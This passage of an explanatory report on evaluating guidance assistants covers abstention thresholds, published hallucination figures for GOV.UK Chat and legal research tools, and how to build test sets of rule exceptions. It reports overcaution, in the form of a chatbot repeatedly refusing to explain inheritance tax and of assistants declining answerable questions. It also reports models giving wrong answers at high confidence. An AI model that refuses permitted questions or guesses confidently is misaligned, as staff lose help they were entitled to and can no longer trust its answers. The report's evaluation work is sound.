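| 70–89% | 25 | 5 |
| 50–69% | 20 | 8 |
| Below 50% | 15 | 10 |

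Raising the threshold withholds the groups at the bottom first.

| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Error among answered | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25 | 25.0% | 0 |
| 50% | 85% | 15 | 17.6% | 5 |
| 70% | 65% | 7 | 10.8% | 17 |
| 90% | 40% | 2 | 5.0% | 37 |

The first step prevents ten wrong answers and withholds only five right ones. The last step prevents five more wrong answers but withholds another 20 right ones. Whether the last step is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with withholding a right one.

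The threshold works here because wrong drafts tend to have low confidence. If confidence had no relation to correctness, an assistant that answered 65 questions would still get about 16 wrong, the same 25% as before. Muhamed and colleagues found that models in their test gave more than 73% of their responses at maximum confidence, although only 40–69% of responses were correct. A threshold cannot separate correct from incorrect responses when both have the maximum score.

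Joren and colleagues found that combining a model's own confidence with a judgement of whether the context was sufficient can help. On one dataset, when Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions, its accuracy on those questions was more than five percentage points higher than with confidence alone. For Gemma on another dataset, adding the judgement made no difference.

Dropped exceptions are a particularly hard case because the general rule is clear and the model has quoted it correctly, so its confidence may well be high. Checking whether repeated answers agree may not help either, as the spacecraft test showed. A threshold that works well on common questions may therefore do little for exception questions, so a team should measure the trade-off for them separately.

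### How much current models guess

Recent tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis show that leading models still differ greatly in their willingness to guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version of its test, which had 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Models are told to answer only if they are confident. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions answered incorrectly among all those the model did not get right:

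guessing rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

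The guessing rate leaves out the questions the model got right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. The October figures are detailed enough to estimate coverage and error for three models. The last two columns of the table and the 65% for Claude Opus 5.5 are calculated from the published scores, counting partly correct answers as unanswered.

| Model | Correct | Guessing rate | Coverage | Error among answered |
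|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 63% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 83% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers of the three models and by far the most wrong ones. The firm's net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, is 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Gemini 4 Argon. These scores are close despite the large difference in wrong answers, which is a good reason to report coverage and error separately.

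This test measures recall without documents, so it does not give the error rate of a retrieval-augmented assistant. Documents supply answers the model does not know, but they can also make it more willing to answer when it should not. A model that rarely guesses from memory might still rely too readily on a related passage. The figures help a team decide which models to try, but the team still has to test those models with its own guidance.

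### When refusals defeat the purpose

A natural objection is that an assistant that often refuses to answer is useless on the questions it was bought to answer. Its confidence will probably be lowest on many of the questions staff cannot answer themselves.

Overall coverage can hide this problem. In the earlier example, staff sent the assistant 90 common questions and 80 exceptions. If it answered all the common questions but only 20 of the exceptions, its coverage would be a reasonable-sounding 65%, even though it had refused three-quarters of the questions staff most needed help with.

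Some of those refusals may be correct. If the guidance does not settle 15 of the 60 refused exceptions, no assistant could have answered those 15 from it, and the other 45 are failures. The central team can use a record of the 15 to decide what guidance to write. A test should therefore report wrong refusals (the share of answerable questions that the assistant declined) as well as coverage and error. *LIT-RAGBench* cautions that frequent abstention does not necessarily make a model more useful.

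A system can also search again before declining to answer. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* gives the example of a question about the server used in a project. One document names the server and another database holds its specifications, so a single search may produce only a partial answer or "not found". Google's system keeps searching until it rates the context as sufficient. This should reduce refusals when the answer is spread across several documents, though it takes longer. Like other agents, it may still stop searching when it finds a general rule that appears to answer the question.

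The assistant can still help when it abstains. For the merged school, it could give the deadline under each reading of "opened", quote the clause, and name the team that decides. An experienced officer may need only the clause. Many refusals would then count as partial answers, which makes the objection much weaker. The objection remains strong against an assistant that declines most of the exceptions its guidance does settle, because staff would then be better off with a good search tool.

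## What published accuracy figures say about unusual questions

An organisation choosing an assistant often sees a supplier's accuracy figure before testing any itself. That figure depends partly on which questions the testers used, who graded the answers, what counted as correct, and whether unanswered questions lowered the score. Published accounts often leave at least one of these unclear, and few studies score exceptions separately.

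### The 90% figure for GOV.UK Chat

Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) describes two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in an app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest, and the assistant answered 88% of in-scope questions.

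The 90% is based on a sample, not on all 26,000 or so questions. The team scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand in the web pilot and reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions in the app pilot, but the published account does not specify which sample produced the 90%. Subject experts and automated tools, including a language model acting as judge, shared the grading. The account does not give the share that each graded or how often they agreed.

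Assessors rated an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the inaccurate answers addressed only part of the question, so the 10% includes omissions as well as false statements. This standard is sensible for exceptions, because leaving out a condition can do as much harm as stating something false. GDS treats factual accuracy and factual completeness as separate criteria but has not published a score for each, so readers cannot tell from the 90% how often answers lacked a condition.

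If the 90% accuracy figure covers only questions that the assistant answered, about 79% of in-scope questions received an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90), 9% received an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12% received no answer. The 88% answer rate excludes questions outside the scope of government guidance, such as requests for personal advice.

The users were members of the public, who probably ask a different mix of questions than users of a staff assistant. There are also no published scores by type of question. GDS acknowledges that "some edge cases remain" in its search, but it means how people phrase questions, not cases at the boundary of a rule.

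### Smaller tests by outsiders

In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a UK group that works on tax for people with low incomes, asked the newly launched chatbot a series of common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers in detail:

- **Bank interest.** Asked whether £5,000 of interest meant filing a tax return, the chatbot correctly gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income and noted that other factors might still require a return.
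- **A house given to a sister.** The chatbot said that no capital gains tax would arise. In fact the law generally treats a gift as a disposal at market value, so tax may be due.
- **Winter fuel payment.** A user with a £33,000 pension asked whether they had to repay it, and the chatbot answered "No". The £35,000 limit applies to total taxable income, so the answer could be wrong for someone with other income. The chatbot did go on to suggest checking the threshold.

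The consumer organisation Which? asked the chatbot questions that its readers commonly raise. The chatbot repeatedly refused to explain how to reduce inheritance tax. On rental income, it gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance and the reporting limits, but didn't mention that landlords must choose between that allowance and their actual expenses, or that they can't simply deduct mortgage interest. It gave a detailed answer about Making Tax Digital, a new system for reporting income. It also correctly answered a question on the exact boundary of a rule, saying that a person who earns £12,570 does not yet pay income tax.

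Neither organisation published an accuracy rate, but their seven examples show how much a rate depends on the grading rule. The table lists two grades for each answer, based on the testers' comments.

| Question | No clearly false statement | Correct and complete |
|---|---|---|
| Bank interest | Yes | Yes |
| House given to a sister | No | No |
| Winter fuel payment | Yes | No |
| Reducing inheritance tax | Refused | Refused |
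| Rental income | Yes | No |
| Making Tax Digital | Yes | Yes |
| Earnings of £12,570 | Yes | Yes |

If the refusal is excluded, the chatbot scores five out of six (83%) on the lenient rule and three out of six (50%) on the strict one. If the refusal counts as a failure, the scores fall to 71% and 43%. The same seven answers can therefore score as high as 83% or as low as 43%, depending on how they are graded. None of these percentages estimates the chatbot's accuracy, because the testers chose both the questions and the examples to publish.

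### How both sets of results can be right

LITRG's tests suggested an accuracy below 90%, although it cautions that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. Both results could be correct, partly because the government's figure averages over all topics. Suppose a quarter of the pilot questions concerned tax. An assistant that answered 78% of those and 94% of the rest correctly would score 90% overall.

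The topics people ask about can also change after release. According to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026), users had asked more than 15,000 questions since a soft launch in March, with the strongest demand for tax, driving and transport, and benefits. If tax questions are now more common than in the pilots and the chatbot is less accurate on them, its overall accuracy would be lower than in the pilots.

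Chance also affects test results. An assistant that answers 90% of questions correctly would still get at least two wrong in about a quarter of tests with ten randomly chosen questions.

The chatbot's knowledge base may be another reason. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), a later account of LITRG's tests, notes that the chatbot uses general GOV.UK guidance but not HMRC's manuals, which contain the tax authority's detailed technical guidance. *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries*, from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants, therefore warns that the tool may not suit more complex questions. If an exception appears only in a manual, the chatbot cannot find it. Graders might also classify a question about that exception as out of scope, and the failure would then not affect the 88% or the 90%.

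### A benchmark with labelled questions

A benchmark that labels its questions by type could help separate these effects. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), Majithia, Shinde and colleagues used a language model to write 22,066 questions and answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages, and labelled each question as procedural, instructional, informational or comparative. However, they do not report results by type, and none of the labels identifies exceptions. They also tested the models without search, so their results do not measure a retrieval-augmented assistant.

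On a sample of 500 questions scored from 0 to 1, ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but a mean of only 0.81, so most of its answers were close to perfect while a minority were very poor. Every model in the test had a mean below its median.

Some of the poor answers overlooked a condition that affected the correct answer. The Open Data Institute, which led the research, reports that one model told a pregnant woman she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. The same model gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines the return it must file and the due date. These examples were selected, so they do not show what share of the poor answers had this cause.

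The scoring method could also hide a missing exception. It breaks each answer into separate claims and combines two measures:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 1

The recall measure counts supported claims regardless of which expected facts they cover. Suppose the expected answer about the school grant has three facts: the March deadline, the June deadline for new schools, and the clause about trusts. An answer that makes three supported claims about the March deadline and never mentions new schools would score 1 on both measures.

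### The Stanford study of legal research tools

Lawyers' research tools are closer to a staff assistant, because their users are professionals who often ask about unsettled or unusual points. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three such tools in spring 2024 (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). The Stanford-led team registered its questions publicly before running them, so it could not pick them based on how the tools performed. It added Westlaw's main research tool in a second round (LawSites, *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates*, 2024).

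The 202 questions fell into four categories:

- **General research (80 questions)** covered legal doctrine, what courts had decided, and practice questions for the bar exam.
- **Jurisdiction or time (70)** covered overturned cases, recent developments and points on which US appeal courts disagree.
- **False premise (22)** contained a mistake about the law.
- **Factual recall (30)** asked for simple facts, such as the author of a judgment.

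People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it. They counted it as incomplete if it refused to answer the question, or if it was correct but had no citations. A separate grader agreed with the original label on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers | Average length in words |
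|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over one in six | Nearly half | 175 |

The fifth column, calculated from the others, shows why unanswered questions matter. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have similar hallucination rates across all questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers, and nearly half of the complete ones contained a hallucination. It searched only articles by the company's own lawyers, so it lacked the material to answer many of the questions. Westlaw's longer answers may partly explain its higher rate, because each extra statement could be wrong.

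The results by category only weakly support the idea that errors are concentrated in unusual questions. Hallucinations were slightly more common on questions about jurisdiction or time, but were also common on general research questions. Accuracy was highest on false-premise questions. These small differences do not rule out a larger effect for exceptions, because no category isolates exceptions and many of the general research questions were difficult.

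Magesh and colleagues suggest a reason to expect errors on exceptions. A model may have seen much more training text about a broad rule than about the special rule that overrides it, and may follow its training even when the search has found the special rule. They did not test this explanation separately.

They also graded incomplete answers more leniently than the government did, counting an answer as correct if everything in it was true and relevant, even if it did not fully address the question. If a user asked for the grant deadline in general, an answer that gave only 31 March might pass under that rule and fail under GDS's. The same answer to a question about Birchwood would fail under both.

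### The dispute over what counts as a hallucination

The vendors had used narrower definitions of hallucination. Magesh and colleagues cite an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, who appeared to count only invented cases, statutes or regulations. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", a claim that holds if every link leads to a real document. Under that definition, a tool could cite a real case that contradicts its answer and still not count as hallucinating. Lexis+ AI, for example, gave a test for abortion restrictions that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, and cited a real case that described it.

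The broader definition is more useful to someone relying on the answer, and recent court records support it. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a point it did not support. Such errors are common among known cases, but the tracker can't provide an error rate for any tool because it doesn't count the answers that caused no trouble.

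Another objection is that the results are old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study predates two products, Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel and LexisNexis' Protégé. Magesh and colleagues also noticed the tools' answers changing during the tests. The percentages are now best treated as historical, but the distinction between false, unsupported and incomplete answers is still useful.

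### Comparing AI with lawyers

The most useful later test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), also measured how well lawyers did. It used 200 US legal research questions from law firms. Three legal products and ChatGPT answered them in July 2025. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

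The AI products scored 78–81% for accuracy and the lawyers scored 71%, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). An organisation that rejects an assistant for its errors should therefore consider how many its staff make on the same questions.

These figures are average marks, not percentages of correct answers. Graders marked each answer from 0 to 3 for accuracy. An answer with the right conclusion but a minor omission could earn 2, so a product that made such an omission every time could still score 67%. Failure to answer earned 0, although some products received partial marks for explaining why they could not find a source. The scores therefore cannot be compared with Stanford's, and the rise from 65% to about 80% does not measure progress.

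The AI products and the lawyers also made different kinds of errors, which the averages don't show. The AI products had the higher overall score on three-quarters of the questions, but the lawyers received fewer zeros. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers often gave correct but brief answers, which lost marks for missing elements. An organisation that mainly wants to avoid completely wrong answers might therefore prefer the lawyers' results despite their lower average.

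The lawyers did better on four of the ten question types, especially where a question called for context or judgement. On the 14 questions about more than one jurisdiction, scores averaged 14 points lower than on the others.

In two of Vals AI's examples of unusual questions, the AI products outscored the lawyers on one and scored lower on the other. The first asked whether the US Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations. The full answer was that it generally does not, with limited exceptions for some that act for profit or for their members' financial benefit. The AI products scored 80–100% because they explained the exceptions, while the lawyers scored 18%. The second asked about remedies when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognised that this concerned the sale of securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and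 80%, and some took the question to be about property.

Unlike the failures described earlier, the first example shows that current assistants can find and explain exceptions, sometimes better than professionals. However, it is only one question, and it was about the rule in general, so the assistant did not have to notice that an exception applied to a particular organisation.

Vendor selection may also have favoured the products, because vendors took part voluntarily and could withdraw before publication. LawSites reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part and that vLex, another large vendor, withdrew. The prompts also told each product which jurisdiction and kind of law to search, so the products did not have to work these out themselves.

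### Legal tests from 2026

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight retrieval-augmented systems on the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. They broke each answer into claims and checked the claims against reference material. Depending on the system, between 8% and 48% of answers contained a hallucination, meaning at least one claim that the material did not support.

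Some hallucination rates depend heavily on whether unsupported claims count as hallucinations. For one system built on GPT-5, 36.2% of answers about the GDPR contained an unsupported claim, but only 5.3% contained a claim that the evidence contradicted. A supplier could describe the same answers as 64% or 95% free of hallucinations.

Das and colleagues used the same four question categories as the Stanford study, but they left questions about jurisdiction or time out of their analysis because their main set had only three. They also ran six of the systems on 142 new questions from a legal expert. All six had their highest hallucination rate on the 26 GDPR questions with false premises. The two GPT-5 systems had rates of 23% and 31% on these, compared with 16% on general research questions. The pattern was less consistent for Luxembourg law.

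This differs from the Stanford result, in which accuracy was highest on false-premise questions. The two studies used different systems, questions and definitions, and both had small samples, so neither settles whether assistants are good at correcting mistaken users.

Demir's study shows that a high score can depend on the right answer always being available. It used CaseHOLD, a test in which a model reads an extract from a court opinion and chooses which of five descriptions matches what a cited case decided. The best conventional language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose correctly 88.2% of the time. Demir then replaced the right description with a similar but wrong one in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions and added the option "none of these". On those questions, Gemini chose a wrong description 37.8% of the time. The other five conventional models did so more often, up to 85.6%.

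These models were mostly small or inexpensive and had little time to reason, and multiple-choice answers are easier to score than written ones. Even so, the test resembles a case where retrieval misses the needed information. An accuracy figure from questions whose answers are always available would not reveal this weakness.

### What an overall score can reveal about exceptions

An overall error rate sets an upper limit on the error rate for exceptions:

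highest possible error rate on exceptions = overall error rate ÷ exceptions' share of the test

If a system scores 90% and exceptions make up a quarter of the test, it got at most 40% of them wrong. If they make up half, the limit is 20%. But if they make up a tenth or less, the system could get every exception wrong and still score 90%. In each case, it could also have made all its mistakes on other questions. None of these studies reports what share of its questions involved exceptions, so readers can't use the overall scores to calculate a useful limit on the error rate for exceptions.

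The tests of rule-following described earlier are better evidence that exceptions cause errors, because their designers controlled the rules and the facts. Studies of complete products better show that errors persist in realistic use and that experienced professionals also make many errors. Neither kind of study measures how often a particular assistant makes errors on the exceptions in an organisation's own guidance.

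Even less evidence has been published on assistants for government staff. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), from the UK campaign group Open Rights Group, examines two Home Office tools. One searches asylum policy, and the group found no quality check on the text it generates. The other summarises asylum cases, and spot checks during live use found a higher error rate than in its pilot. The second tool does a different job from a guidance assistant, but the result is a reason not to assume that a tool will be as accurate after release as it was in its pilot.

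The CitizenQuery-UK questions are public, so with little extra work researchers could label those that depend on an exception and score them separately, using a measure that checks for the exception itself. A supplier that has kept its graded answers could do the same. A buyer can reasonably ask for that score, the number of questions it covers, and the number the assistant declined to answer.

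## Building a test set of exceptions

Published scores rarely measure exceptions separately, and none covers an organisation's own guidance, so a team has to measure its assistant's errors on exceptions itself. The team needs realistic questions, answers that its experts agree on, and a grading method that detects missing conditions.

### Where to find the questions

The best place to start is the expert team's inbox, which holds the questions that colleagues could not answer themselves, in their own words. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) describes one test built from questions people had asked an internal assistant at the software company Pega. An expert removed irrelevant questions and corrected the assistant's answers, leaving 94 questions. A team without such records can ask its future users. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and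 Gawlik, 2026) reports a survey of students at a Warsaw university faculty about questions they had recently needed answered, which collected 322 questions from 89 students.

Escalations, complaints and appeals add cases in which someone disputed an answer, but they are a skewed sample. If an officer wrongly tells Ashgrove that it is in time, the mistake comes to light when the grants team rejects the application, but a school like Birchwood that is wrongly told it is too late may never apply or complain.

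Old replies are also unreliable as answer keys. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 98 consultation notes written by clinicians and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. In the larger of their two collections, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. An emailed answer may likewise omit a condition that both correspondents took for granted, so an expert should check each answer against the guidance.

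The second source is the guidance. A team can search it for words that often introduce exceptions, such as "unless", "except", "notwithstanding" and "provided that", as NormBench did. This can uncover exceptions that staff never ask about because they don't know the exceptions exist. But it can also miss exceptions that contain none of these words. In the grant rule, "unless" introduces the counter-exception, but the exception reads "Schools opened since 1 January may apply until 30 June". The team should therefore also look for dates, definitions and cross-references, and read the text around each match.

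The third source is the experts' memory. *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* reports that the economists who worked on the assistant wrote 60 questions with model answers and sources. The only published example is about what a good assessment of the effects on small businesses should include, and answering it doesn't require knowing an exception. Experts are more likely to recall exceptions if the team asks them which cases they have seen colleagues get wrong.

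Whatever its source, an exception question needs facts that trigger the exception. In *From Statute to Control Flow*, outlines raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy by about six points on questions where an exception applied, but by only half a point across all questions whose rule contained an exception. A test that mixes questions where the exception applies with questions where it doesn't can hide both failures and improvements.

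### Sorting questions into strata

A stratum is a group of questions of one kind that the team scores separately. Five features are worth recording for each question:

| Feature | Possible values | Example from the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Exception depth | General rule, exception, counter-exception | Ashgrove's deadline depends on the counter-exception |
| Documents needed | One, or several | The exception is in a separate annex |
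| Date dependence | Current rule, or an earlier or transitional one | An appeal about last year's deadline |
| Missing facts | None, a fact the user can supply, or a point the guidance does not settle | The user omits the opening date |
| Cost of error | Low, medium, high | A school loses a grant it was entitled to |

These values make 108 combinations, far too many to fill. A practical test set can use exception depth for the main strata, add separate strata for missing facts and unsettled points, and record the other features as labels. It must also include a stratum of general-rule questions, because telling a model to look harder for exceptions can make it apply them to people who don't qualify, as happened in the spacecraft test.

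Most of these labels follow from the text, but how serious an error would be is a matter of judgement, so that label needs a written definition. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same medical details without a written definition, the models' agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A different pair of models, given a written definition, reached 0.66 on a larger set. A clinician outside the study then applied the definition to 12 findings and matched nine grades exactly, with the other three within one grade.

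The team should assign all labels before running the assistant. Otherwise the team may be tempted to reclassify an embarrassing failure as an unsettled question.

### Changing one decisive fact

Ashgrove and Birchwood are matched questions, meaning they are identical except for one fact that changes the answer. If an assistant gets only one right, that fact points to the clause it mishandled.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, used this method to test whether language models notice that an answer cites an outdated document. They took 48 technical internet standards that newer standards had replaced, and wrote four answers for each:

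- The first cites the old standard after its replacement, which is wrong.
- The second cites the new standard, which is right.
- The third cites the old standard on a date before its replacement, which is right.
- The fourth cites a different old standard that a newer one has updated but not replaced, which is also right.

A model that flags every old document would catch the error in the first answer but wrongly reject the third. One model in their pilot did almost exactly that.

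For the grant, the team can vary the trust's status, the opening date or the application date. It should give credit for a pair only if both answers are right. An assistant that told every school it was too late would get half the questions right but none of the pairs. One that guessed yes or no at random would get about half the questions and a quarter of the pairs right. The team can also change a fact that should make no difference, such as the number of pupils, to check that the answer stays the same.

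### A test set for the school grant

The nine questions below cover the grant rule. As before, last year's deadline was 28 February.

| Kind | Question | Expected answer | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General case | Cedarwood opened in 2010 and applied on 15 May. Is it in time? | No. Its deadline was 31 March. | Applying the exception to an established school |
| Exception | Birchwood opened on 1 February, belongs to no trust and applied on 15 May. Is it in time? | Yes. New schools outside a claiming trust have until 30 June. | Retrieval miss or dropped exception |
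| Counter-exception | Ashgrove opened on 1 February, belongs to a trust that already claims and applied on 15 May. Is it in time? | No. New schools in a claiming trust do not get the later deadline. | Stopping at the exception |
| Irrelevant condition | Dalebrook opened in 2010, belongs to a trust that already claims and applied on 10 February. Is it in time? | Yes. It applied before 31 March, and its trust's claim does not matter. | Attaching the trust clause to the whole rule |
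| Missing fact | We opened in February. Can we apply in May? | Yes, unless the school's trust already claims. Asking about the trust is also acceptable. | Assuming the missing fact |
| Silent guidance | How many days after approval does the grant arrive? | The guidance does not cover this. Ask the grants team. | Inventing an answer |
| Unsettled point | Two old schools merged in February under a new name. Can the merged school apply in May? | The guidance does not settle whether it counts as new. Refer to the grants team. | Choosing an interpretation |
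| Earlier version | Cedarwood applied on 15 March last year. Was it in time? | No. Last year's deadline was 28 February. | Using the current rule |
| False premise | Birchwood opened in February, belongs to no trust and missed the 31 March deadline. How does it appeal? | It does not need to. It has until 30 June. | Accepting the user's mistake |

An assistant that applied only the general rule would still reach the right conclusion for three of the first four schools. The answer key therefore has to cover the reasons as well as the conclusion. For Ashgrove, a correct answer would have to mention both the later deadline for new schools and the trust's claim, which rules out that deadline.

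A complete answer key also lists the passages that support the answer, the version of the guidance, any acceptable alternatives, and errors that make the whole answer wrong. Giving 31 March as Birchwood's deadline is one such error.

### Lessons from three benchmarks

The makers of OGCaReBench, CRAwLeR and NormBench all used language models to draft material, then discarded or corrected much of it.

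For OGCaReBench, Lee and colleagues randomly drew 1,500 recent medical case reports that few other articles had cited. A language model identified the decision that made each report worth publishing and wrote a question that stopped just before it. The researchers discarded reports that merely applied a standard treatment to a rare disease, because those cases didn't require an unusual decision. A second model then changed details such as the patient's age and added unrelated illnesses, without changing the answer. Eight physicians rated the questions from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept only the 639 that scored 4 or 5. A guidance team can also add irrelevant details to its questions and have experts rate them.

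CRAwLeR is a better template for testing exceptions stored apart from their rules, because its questions depend on linked passages. To build it, Jalocha and Michelsen rewrote the instructions for their question-writing model over eight rounds, reading 30 to 35 questions each time. They kept only 5% of the Danish candidates and 7% of the Polish ones. In their final check, five of the six faulty questions in the Polish sample came from lists whose opening line was in a different passage from the items.

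A team building a release test should not remove questions that ordinary search could solve, because that would make the assistant's error rate look higher than it is.

NormBench shows that experts are most needed for rules with nested exceptions or overlapping clauses. A language model drafted the structure of each rule, and six people with legal training corrected it. In a sample of 200 drafts, 40% had the right structure without changes, but this fell to 25% for rules with nested exceptions and 18% for rules with overlapping clauses. The project took about 232 expert hours for 2,290 provisions, or six minutes each on average. To check whether the drafts had biased the experts, the researchers also had people annotate 100 items from scratch, and the results closely matched the corrected versions.

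### Questions written by a language model

A language model can quickly write hundreds of test questions, usually from one passage at a time. Given only the first sentence of the grant rule, it might write "By what date must schools apply for the grant?" with the answer "31 March". Search would find that passage easily because the question repeats its words. The question doesn't test the exception, and a grader using its incomplete answer key might mark down an assistant that correctly added the June deadline.

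*FormBench* (2026), a test of patent search, measured how search scores change when questions repeat less of the source passage's wording. A second model reworded 1,500 generated questions, which cut the weighted share of their vocabulary found in the source passage from 69% to 26%. Scores fell, most sharply for keyword search. Part of the drop may be due to meaning lost in the rewording, which the researchers had not yet checked.

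Kucia and Gawlik compared the students' questions with 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook had generated from the faculty's web pages and documents. A typical generated question asked, in a full sentence, about the administrative conditions for registering for the next semester. The students wrote things like "Session end date?"

| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
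| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| No single page with the answer | 0% | 49% |
| Recall@5, embedding search | 85% | 55% |
| Recall@5, hybrid search | 90% | 53% |

The recall figures for students cover only the 165 questions that had a page with the answer. Hybrid search looked clearly better on the generated questions, but on the students' questions it was no better than embedding search in the same software and took 1.7 times as long. Staff who use official terms may gain more from hybrid search, but a team can only find out by testing with real questions.

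Kucia and Gawlik's results also need to be compared with a baseline, because the students asked about a few pages so often that a system returning the same five pages every time would have scored 55%.

Van Elburg and colleagues compared generated questions with human ones across four collections. Assistants scored lower on the human questions, but search settings, such as the number of passages to retrieve, ranked in a fairly similar order on both kinds. The rankings of language models often differed and were sometimes reversed. The study compared only four search settings and at most five models, so it is modest evidence for using generated questions to tune the search, and a warning against using them to choose the model.

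Giving the generator the exception as well as the rule solves one problem, but ideas from the answer can then slip into the queries it writes. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) examines this effect. A model given the whole grant rule might write, "Does the extended deadline for new schools apply to Birchwood?" An officer who did not know about the extension would never ask that, and the wording makes the exception easier for the search to find.

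Real examples help a model write test questions. In *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026), a model wrote search queries after seeing ones that people had written. Experts who compared the model's queries with the human-written ones had no preference 78% of the time. A team could similarly have a model reword real exception questions and have an expert confirm that each version still has the same answer.

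### Agreeing the answer key

Experts often give the same written answer different marks, even when they have a model solution. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes a study in which 15 or 16 examiners marked each of 15 German law scripts on an 18-point scale. The highest and lowest marks for a script differed by 6.47 points on average. In another German study, the gap was 5.25 points among examiners without a grading scheme and 2.94 among those with one.

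A grading scheme should divide the answer into conditions that an examiner can mark as present or absent. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) reports an agreement score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect, between two lawyers using a scheme that assessed each legal issue separately.

The scheme also has to specify which errors are fatal. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a language model graded three written judgments using the examination committee's criteria. The model gave them 85 to 90 marks out of 100, but the committee had given them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. The same could happen with the grant if Birchwood's key had five equally weighted items. An answer that cited the right guidance, used the right dates and explained the general rule could score 80% while telling the school it was too late.

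Some disagreements are about what the key should require. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that three Thai examiners awarded 1, 7 and 8 marks to the same answer. The candidate had reasoned through a good-faith exception without citing its section number, and one examiner treated the missing citation as decisive. A guidance team should decide in advance whether an answer needs a citation to pass.

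Two experts should answer each exception question separately before comparing notes, so that any disagreements show. If they still disagree after discussing the text, the guidance probably doesn't settle the question, and it should be marked as unsettled in the answer key. Deciding the answer by majority vote would hide that uncertainty.

A language model is a poor substitute for the second expert. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed answer keys for a vocabulary task. They caught 71–86% of the items that researchers had wrongly added, but only 10–15% of the items that the researchers had removed. A model might therefore spot a false condition in a key but overlook a missing exception.

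### Separating search errors from reading errors

For each question, the team should record three results: whether the search found all the necessary passages, whether the model answered correctly in the oracle test, and whether the full system answered correctly. Together, these results suggest what to fix.

| All passages found? | Oracle test | Full system | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
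| No | Right | Wrong | Retrieval miss |
| Yes | Wrong | Wrong | Dropped exception or another reading error |
| Yes | Right | Wrong | Distraction by other passages, or chance variation |
| No | Wrong | Wrong | Problems with both search and reading |
| No | Right | Right | Right from memory or by accident |

The oracle test for Ashgrove must include the clause about trusts, or the team will blame the model for an error caused by the missing passage. If the guidance doesn't cover a case, there is no correct passage to include, so the team can instead give the model the most closely related passages and check that it abstains.

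### Using a language model as the grader

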